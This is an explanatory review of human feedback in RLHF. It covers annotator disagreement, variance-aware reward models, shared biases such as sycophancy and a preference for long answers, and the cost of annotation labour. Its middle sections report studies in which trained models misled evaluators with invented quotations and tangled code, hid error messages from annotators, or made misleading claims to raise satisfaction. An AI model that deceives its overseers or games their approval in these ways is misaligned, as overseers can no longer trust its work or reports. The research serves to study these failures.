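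These were also ratings of how harmful prompts are, whereas RLHF usually learns from comparisons of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had tried two simpler filters on their summary comparisons. Dropping labels that annotators were less confident about made the reward model less accurate, and dropping the annotators who agreed least with others did not help.

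Ghafouri and colleagues make a safer proposal, which is to show each annotator 5% to 8% of items twice, with at least 20 others in between. Inconsistent answers would reveal slips and non-attitudes, but not which was which. The check would also miss annotators who consistently interpret the question differently from one another. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply that meaning consistently. Clearer instructions might remove their disagreement, whereas personalised rewards would preserve it.

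### Majority votes and averages

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on disputed labels. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. The 27,375 ratings covered 1,761 answers, each rated by about three people. Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, though any difference on the five-point scale counted as disagreement.

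The team trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using the toxicity ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rating per answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and concluded that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging, which also removes disagreement, did almost as well as keeping every rating. The average of 1, 1 and 4 is 2, while the majority vote is 1, so averaging keeps some information about strength that voting discards. Averaging also reduces random error, which would explain why it did better than a single rating. Using only unanimous answers probably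 did poorly in large part because removing the others left little data.

The experiment therefore gives a good reason not to take majority votes, but only weak evidence that minority opinions themselves improved the models. The researchers also chose a single goal, lower toxicity, and a model can become less toxic without representing its raters' different views any better.

Group differences explain only part of the disagreement. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but agreement within each group was only 0.38 (alpha). Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. That difference was less than half the one between models trained on every rating and models trained on the majority vote.

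Muhumuza and colleagues had less success with preserving disagreement. A classifier trained on vote shares was right on 57.7% of disputed posts, compared with 57.9% for one trained on majority votes and 54.5% for one with a separate output for each annotator. The test accepts only one correct label per post, so it gives no credit for representing a minority view. However, the models that kept more of the disagreement were less confident when they were wrong. On posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 71% with majority votes to 65% with vote shares and 50% with separate outputs.

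### A split vote and a near-tie

A reward model trained on vote shares can learn that 64% of people prefer one answer, but it can't represent why the vote was close. Everyone may find the two answers almost equally good, or one answer may delight some people and annoy others. The Bradley-Terry model gives both cases the same small score gap.

A variance-aware reward model predicts two numbers for each answer, an average score $r$ and a spread $s$. If people's scores follow a bell curve, then

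$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose two answers differ by 0.1 in average score and each has a spread of 0.2. The formula predicts a 64% preference for the better one. If the difference is 1 and each spread is 2, it predicts 64% again. The first case is a near-tie and the second a split vote.

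The example also shows why comparisons alone aren't enough to train such a model. Multiplying every average and every spread by ten doesn't change the model's predictions, so comparisons can't determine the scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two extra labels per answer solve the problem. The labels record whether the answer's quality is above each of two fixed thresholds, which sorts answers into bad, middling and good.

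Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and that 84% of judgments put an answer above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one. On a bell curve, the lower threshold is then one spread below the average, and the upper threshold equals the average. The average is therefore 1 and the spread is 2. Almost everyone would find an answer with an average of 0.1 and a spread of 0.2 middling.

Zhang and colleagues had already trained a variance-aware model, using annotators' reports of whether a preference was slight or strong. They tested whether it could pick out the pairs that strongly divided people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, because they tended to give divided pairs score gaps as large as those for pairs that people agreed on. The variance-aware model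 was still weak at detecting division, but it predicted which answer annotators preferred about as accurately as the ordinary models did.

Fang and colleagues report larger gains. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 79.4% for Bradley-Terry, 78.7% for a variance-aware model without thresholds, and 79.9% to 83.8% for variance-aware models with thresholds. They also trained policies with PPO and scored the answers with a separate reward model. The quality of the answers soon fell when the reward came from a model trained on majority votes or from a variance-aware model without thresholds, but it did not when the variance-aware model had thresholds.

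However, the threshold labels came from other reward models and AI judges, and none of the rival models had that help. Some of the improvement may come from the judges' knowledge rather than from a better account of disagreement. A large spread also doesn't show whether people hold opposing values or nobody cares enough to rate the answer carefully.

### When errors average out

Developers have a reasonable defence for using noisy labels, which is that random errors cancel out in a large dataset. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer an answer, and every annotator picks the wrong button with probability $e$. The share of labels in its favour is then

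$$\tilde p=(1-2e)\,p+e$$

As long as the error rate $e$ is below one half, the answer that most people prefer still gets most of the labels, but errors shrink the gap between scores. With $e$ at 0.18, a 90% preference appears as 76%, and the Bradley-Terry gap falls from 2.2 to 1.1. The policy then behaves as if the KL penalty on that pair were about twice as strong. A noise-robust reward model builds the error rate into its predictions to undo the shrinkage, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that 10% of choices were random. Errors also make each label less informative. When preferences are nearly even, the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many labels with $e$ at 0.18 as it would without errors.

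Experience with RLHF partly supports the defence. Reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons predicted quite accurately how often crowdworkers would prefer an answer, even though agreement between crowdworkers and researchers was low. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

Independent slips would produce nearly the same improvement. If annotators and researchers all slip 17% of the time, single labels match the researchers' labels 72% of the time, and three-person votes match them 78% of the time. Voting would have produced no improvement if the disagreement came only from coin tosses on a fixed set of pairs, so non-attitudes can't be the whole explanation. A stable minority of 17% would fit just as well as slips. But researchers who discussed their comparisons agreed about 95% of the time,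 which suggests that many of their disagreements were slips, unless some of them gave way.

Averaging over many labels does not remove errors that depend on what is in the answers. If annotators miss 10% of obvious faults and 40% of subtle ones, the reward model learns to penalise subtle faults less, however many labels it gets. Annotators with no settled view may all respond to the same surface feature, such as the order of the answers or a confident tone, and the reward model then learns that feature more precisely from a larger dataset. Biases that most annotators share persist for the same reason.

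Stable differences between annotators average out only across many people, and a few people often supply most of the labels. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data. If 18% of the public hold a certain view, a random group of 20 could easily include from one to seven people who hold it. Collecting more labels from the same 20 people would not bring the estimate closer to the public's view.

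## What annotators are unable to judge

Collecting more labels cancels out random mistakes, but when most annotators make the same mistake, it only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Suppose the worse of two answers has a fault that most people miss, so that each annotator, choosing independently, picks the better answer only 40% of the time. A majority vote among five annotators is then right 32% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right only 2% of the time.

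Critics of RLHF expect this to happen more often as models take on harder work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Annotators judge an answer by what they can see of it.
2. Some faults are invisible to them, given their knowledge, time and tools.
3. Training makes whatever they reward more common.
4. Hidden faults therefore persist, and may grow.

A fault that annotators are unable to judge may grow during training, but only if it comes with something they like, as when a model drops a justified doubt and so sounds more confident. If the fault has no effect on annotators' choices, training neither strengthens nor weakens it.

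### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some answers sound authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found errors in these shares of the answers:

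| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages seem to be based on only 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the true order of the error rates is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to be due to chance.

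Crowdworkers could in principle have caught these errors, because they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But their rates of pay imply that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, which leaves little time for checking.

Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with extensive RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

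### Long answers

An annotator can see at a glance that an answer is long and full of lists, but needs time to check whether it is right. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest bias towards length in human preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF can greatly amplify such slight biases.

RLHF can amplify a small bias in annotators' choices. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the longer answer's reward is then 0.20 higher. If the reference policy produces each answer half the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy produces the longer one 88% of the time.

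Preference models can also overvalue bulleted and numbered lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests this may be because lists are common in the answers annotators prefer. But not all newer reward models favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, and four were better at picking the correct solution when it was the concise one. One model based on Llama 8B picked the correct solution 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose.

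Removing the length bias has a drawback, because people sometimes have good reason to want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that weakened the link between length and reward, but both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

### Agreeable answers

Researchers have studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, more than any other shared bias. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then used the features to predict which answer the crowdworkers had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but the effect was small. No feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than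 about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

The team then had a language model write answers to users who stated one of 266 common misconceptions. Some answers corrected the user and explained why, and others agreed persuasively. Crowdworkers with no internet access usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they made mistakes because they could not tell which answer was true, not because they were flattered.

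The reward model for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable answer above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. This was a severe test because each agreeable answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Training with this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

More recent work complicates the claim that annotators like flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They used a language model to grade how agreeable answers were in three datasets of human choices, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

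| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless, but the figure of 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own questions, is worrying. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries slightly preferred answers that resisted invalid claims of this kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to who the annotators are and what they are asked to do.

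The direction of the bias matters because training can amplify it either way, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. In the calculation above, if 55% of annotators preferred a correction to an agreeable answer, training would cut the share of agreeable answers from 50% to 12%.

Evidence from finished models fits the view that post-training causes some sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every post-trained one. But post-training includes much besides human preferences. OLMo 3 learned to cave in from pairs of answers that no annotator had compared, which developers built by assuming the larger model's answer was better. Most of the evidence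 that preference data causes sycophancy is observational, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

### Approval of wrong answers

The most direct test of the argument is whether people become worse at spotting a model's errors after it goes through RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

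The team trained the reading model with PPO against two reward models, one specific to the task and one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
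|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged their answers less accurately than chance. The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and convincing invented quotations. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried.

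Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found serious problems in the training code. The reward models for the reading task did not receive the passage, so they couldn't reward answers for being correct. The policy received only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

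Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, this time showing both models the whole passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings.

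This removes much of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. However, Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage and still approved more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people in a hurry can miss faults, and that training may produce persuasion when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the truth. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

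### Judging from a partial view

When a model browses the web or runs commands, much of its work never reaches the annotator at all. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $o(s)$ the part the annotator sees, and $G(s)$ the true value of what happened. The annotator has a belief $B(s'\mid o)$ about what might have happened, and judges by the average value under that belief. The reward model therefore learns

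$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

instead of $G(s)$.

Suppose an assistant fails to install a program. A failure with a visible error message is worth −5, a failure with the message hidden is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. An annotator who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure values the log at $0.1\times(-6)=-0.6$. This is higher than −5, so the reward model gives hiding the error a higher reward than showing it. If the annotator thought the chance was 90%, the empty log would be worth −5.4, and hiding the error would get a lower reward than showing it.

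Lang and colleagues prove that failures of this kind take one of two forms, or both. For a policy $\pi$, let $J$ be its average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as annotators see it. Let $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ be the average amounts by which they overestimate and underestimate its results. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

If RLHF leads to a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, annotators must overestimate it more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, such as hiding error messages. They call the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to make good work visible. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the user doesn't want because the annotator would otherwise suspect it of skipping a step.

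The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that what the annotator sees depends only on what happened. It also applies to DPO. It shows what kind of failure occurs but not how large it is, and the failure may be small if the hidden events hardly matter.

A developer who knew what annotators could see and what they believed about the rest could build that knowledge into the reward model. Doing so produced the best policy in three of four small simulations, while ordinary RLHF did not find it in any of them. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons could show how much the annotator would mind the suppression.

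### Feedback after the consequences

Annotators could also wait to rate an answer until they see the outcome of following it. A shopper may be pleased with a chatbot's advice until the television arrives without the promised resolution. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured this kind of failure in a simulated marketplace. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading half-truths more common.

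Waiting for real consequences is slow, and can be harmful if the advice is bad. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating them. After the chatbot gives its advice, a simulated user decides what to do and another model predicts the result. An evaluator compares two conversations only after these steps. An optimistic answer can raise a shopper's hopes but can't change the simulated result of buying a particular television, so the chatbot has less to gain from exaggerating.

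The team trained chatbots to give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses, using Llama-3.1-70B as both the evaluator and the simulator. They tested two versions of the shopping chatbot on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

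| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing has a utility of 0, so the average participant would have done better to ignore the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The ratings people gave at the end of the conversation barely reflected this.

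The participants were real, but a language model supplied all the training labels, so the study doesn't show that human annotators would have rewarded the same false claims. The simulator's task was also easy, since a table of product features settled whether a television met the requirement. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to distort its advice, provided the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user. But an inaccurate simulator can still reward bad advice. For a medical question that annotators can't judge, a developer would need a simulator with more medical knowledge than the annotators have.

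### Experts and crowdworkers

Many developers hire annotators who know the subject. MultiPref allows a direct comparison of crowdworkers and experts, because two of each judged every one of its 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs of answers. To compare experts with crowdworkers fairly, Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the members of each group agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. These differences were about as common when the models behind the two answers were far apart in quality as when they were close.

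Expertise therefore changes the labels, but the comparison can't show that it improves them, because MultiPref has no correct answers to check them against. A single expert's judgment is also a weak standard if another expert disagrees with it half the time.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports seemingly more encouraging results from more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89.

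However, the team calculated this figure after filtering. Each pair had three to five labels, and they kept the three that agreed most, then discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. MultiPref's 50.1% comes from unfiltered labels, so the two figures aren't comparable. Agreement was no higher for science and code than for general questions, where annotators needed no special qualifications. If one specialist notices a subtle error that three others miss, the filter discards the correct label.

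Reward models trained on the filtered data scored about 10 percentage points above the previous best on two demanding benchmarks. This is evidence that the dataset is good, but its varied tasks and careful quality control may also have contributed to the gain. Nobody had crowdworkers label the same pairs, so it is unknown how much the specialists contributed.

### More time, better tools and AI critiques

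The time annotators have may matter as much as their credentials. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from people who read the same passages without a time limit. Evaluators given three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, and guessing between the two options would be wrong 50% of the time. The researchers who found many more factual errors than Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were not specialists in every topic either, but they checked more carefully.

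Tools help only if annotators use them to look for the right faults. The programming evaluators could run any test they liked, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tried slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes in judging them. Telling annotators which faults to look for may help more. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to check for a list of specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores tracked those errors more closely.

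An AI-written critique directs the annotator's attention in a similar way. A language model reads the answer and points to a suspected fault, so the annotator can check that one claim instead of searching the whole text. In debate, a related method, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Both methods rely on the assumption that errors are easier to confirm than to find.

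The critic's mistakes limit how much it helps. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are faulty, and the critic flags half of the faulty answers and a tenth of the sound ones. The annotator gets 5 correct flags and 9 false ones. An annotator who can tell them apart will find five hidden faults, but one who trusts every flag will penalise more sound answers than faulty ones. A 2023 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, which Hosking and colleagues cite, found a similar limit in fact-checking, where language models help people unless the models are convincingly wrong.

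Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though they name William Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques as an exception. Good results on obvious errors are weak evidence that assistance will help with subtle ones, where annotators need it most.

### Annotators who use chatbots

An annotator faced with two long technical answers can paste them into a chatbot and submit its verdict as a human judgment. HelpSteer3-Preference allowed annotators to search the internet but banned language models, and both companies that supplied the annotators took measures to enforce the ban. The paper does not report how many annotators broke it.

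Annotators' secret use of chatbots is hard to detect because it can make a dataset look better. If three annotators consult the same chatbot, their labels will probably agree and raise the kappa score, but reflect only the chatbot's opinion. Filtering for high agreement will tend to keep these labels. The reward model then learns the chatbot's biases, while the developer believes it is learning people's preferences.

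Jha found that three language models agreed 4 to 7 percentage points more often with the majority of MultiPref's crowdworkers than with the majority of its experts. This could happen if some crowdworkers had secretly copied chatbots' verdicts. Jha suggests another explanation, that the models had learned from crowdworkers' preferences, but did not test either one.

### What a typical annotator can still check

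Annotators can still judge most qualities that are visible in the text, such as whether an answer is rude, refuses a reasonable request or uses the wrong language. In Hosking and colleagues' study, chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. People can also judge short summaries of texts they have time to read, and they remain the best authority on whether they enjoyed a story.

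Other tasks are too hard for annotators only at their normal working speed. These include checking every claim in a long answer, judging an argument about a long document, and finding an unusual bug in a short program. Annotators would find many of these faults if they had more time, so developers can address this part of the problem if they are willing to pay for that time.

A typical annotator can't judge specialist science or professional software engineering, even with unlimited time, which is why HelpSteer3-Preference required degrees and work experience. When an AI agent carries out a long task, even an expert can't judge steps that are missing from the log. Developers can avoid human judgment altogether when a test or a proof checker can verify the result. They have no such check for a research plan, a legal strategy or career advice, any of which can persuade every expert who reads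 it and still turn out badly years later.

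## What human annotation costs

Hiring experts, giving annotators more time and repeating checks could all improve labels, but each costs money. Casper and colleagues list this trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback among RLHF's fundamental problems. Its practical importance depends on the total cost. A developer pays for each label, needs many of them, and has to buy more when the model changes. Managing the work and discarding bad batches add to the cost, and some subjects have few qualified people to hire.

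### From hourly pay to a training set

Developers rarely publish the price of a comparison, but figures for pay, working time and dataset size allow a rough estimate. For general questions, a reasonable assumption is $15 an hour, the median wage in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group. Each comparison is assumed to take three minutes, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically spent less than that on a pair of answers. For specialist questions, the assumed rate is $86 an hour, the average claimed by Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data (Fortune, 2026). The half hour assumed for each specialist label is a guess.

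Developers usually buy labels through a company that recruits and supervises the annotators. One such company, Mercor, pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese report on fundraising documents that The Information obtained. At that ratio, a developer pays $1.50 for every dollar of wages. The estimate also assumes 40,000 comparisons, about the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, with three usable labels each. It assumes that the developer discards a third of the labels it buys and collects a new set for each of three successive models.

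| Step | General questions | Specialist questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per label | $15 × 1/20 hour = $0.75 | $86 × 1/2 hour = $43 |
| Price to the developer | $0.75 × 1.5 = $1.125 | $43 × 1.5 = $64.50 |
| Usable labels | 40,000 × 3 = 120,000 | 40,000 × 3 = 120,000 |
| Labels bought | 120,000 × 1.5 = 180,000 | 120,000 × 1.5 = 180,000 |
| Cost of one set | $202,500 | $11.6 million |
| Cost for three models | $607,500 | $34.8 million |

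A specialist label costs an estimated 57 times as much as a general one, because specialists earn 5.7 times as much and take 10 times as long per label. The total therefore depends heavily on the guess that a specialist label takes half an hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of the developer's own staff, who write the instructions and check the results.

The number of labels is also uncertain. Returns from extra comparisons diminish sharply, but annotators' errors raise the number needed for the same precision. The 40,000 assumed here is on the same scale as early projects, in which Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team each collected tens of thousands of judgments.

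### Why comparisons go stale

A comparison between two answers becomes less useful once the model that wrote them has been replaced, even though the better answer is still the better one. Suppose a model often invents sources, and the reward model learns from annotators' choices to penalise this. The next version of the model rarely invents sources but pads its answers with repetition. Few of the old comparisons involve padding, so the reward model has learned little about how much people dislike it and may even score padded answers highly.

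For this reason, Lambert advises developers to collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. He cites research showing that such data works better than public datasets that pool answers from many popular models. Meta gathered its data for Llama 2, released in 2023, in 14 stages. According to *RL Environments*, an online guide, Lambert estimated that Llama 2's later training cost $10 million to $20 million. That averages $0.7 million to $1.4 million per stage, but the comparisons must have cost less because the estimate also covers other parts of the training.

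Answers that people write themselves stay useful longer. A good explanation of a tax rule can serve as an example for any model until the rule changes.

### A six-week contract

Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a data company delivers six weekly batches of preference data. In the first weeks, the two sides are still adjusting the instructions, and the developer expects to throw out more of the data than it will later. By week four or five, the new comparisons should be visibly improving the model.

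This schedule works only if the developer can train on each batch as it arrives and tell the data company what to change. A first-time team may not be ready to do this, and then has to spend the last weeks paying for comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in.

At the prices in the table, $500,000 buys about 444,000 general labels or 7,750 specialist ones. If the developer discards the first two of six equal batches, each usable specialist label costs $96.75 instead of $64.50.

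Money alone doesn't guarantee a good supply of data. Data companies favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and developers have to book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Lambert reports that some data companies delivered what they had agreed to only after customers threatened legal or financial action. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a finished model, and he regards this as a normal cost of the business.

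### What data companies earn and pay

Mercor's recent growth gives an idea of the demand. 周 reports that it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In November, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

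The company's claims about what it pays are roughly consistent with its revenue. Two thirds of $614 million is about $2.3 million a day. Fortune put the figure at about $2 million a day in January, and by August it had passed $4 million, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times feature reprinted in The Star.

That $4 million was shared among 30,000 contractors, or about $133 each. At $86 an hour, this is roughly an hour and a half of work a day, so the typical contractor earns a high rate for few hours. Foody also counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but fewer than 1% of them can be working at once.

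Pay varies widely between jobs. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, puts pay at around $30 an hour on the platform of Surge AI, one of Mercor's main competitors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) takes its rates from a Bloomberg report on recruiters' advertisements. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing for financial advisers.

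| Work | Hourly pay | Type of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data workers | $15 | Median in a survey | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Surge AI's platform | About $30 | Press report | *Feeding the machine* |
| All Mercor experts | $86 | Average claimed by the company | Fortune |
| Financial advisers | $90 to $150 | Advertisement | InvestmentNews |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | Advertisement | PYMNTS |
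| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Advertisement | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights lawyers | Up to $400 | Advertisement | PYMNTS |

Advertised rates are a weaker guide than earnings because advertisements don't show how many people get the job or how many hours they work. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, showed a wide spread within one category. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners advertised $24. The category covers jobs that need very different qualifications, so the same person couldn't necessarily earn twelve times as much by switching platforms.

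### From ranking answers to writing tasks

Early in the AI boom, companies such as Scale AI hired people in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*. Most of the large data companies now recruit professionals, many of them in the United States. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of participants on the British platform Prolific.

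The work has also changed. A feature by Josh Dzieza, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer called Katya who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria a good answer should meet. Each task took several hours, and another worker then reviewed it. The financial advisers in Mercor's listing audit how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's risk tolerance and plans retirement withdrawals.

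A list of criteria like Katya's is called a rubric. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive explains why AI companies need rubrics more than raw text. He has an interest in selling them, but companies also have a good economic reason to buy them. They can use a task and its rubric to grade answers from future models, while a comparison covers only the two answers in front of the annotator.

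Suppose an expert spends four hours on a task at $86 an hour. Including the data company's share, the developer pays $516, or about $103 per run if it uses the task in five training runs. Comparisons collected for the first model, however, would already be losing value by the second model.

Practice environments, simulated programs or websites in which an AI agent carries out tasks, last even longer. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, and that they can be reused for later models.

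Tasks also stop being useful once a model succeeds at every attempt, because all its answers earn the same reward and methods such as GRPO get no training signal from them. The developer then needs harder tasks, which fewer people can write. In an extract on Longreads, Dzieza makes the same point about workers, whose jobs last only until machines can imitate the skill they are paid for.

### What the work costs the workers

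Labels are cheap partly because workers are not paid for all their time. Two thirds of the workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. The median worker was paid for 29 hours a week at $15 an hour, or $435. With eight unpaid hours added, that comes to $11.76 an hour. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, mainly for food and medical care.

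A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and its 160 respondents are not a random sample. They include people who rate search results as well as people who train chatbots. The survey's figures are therefore better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

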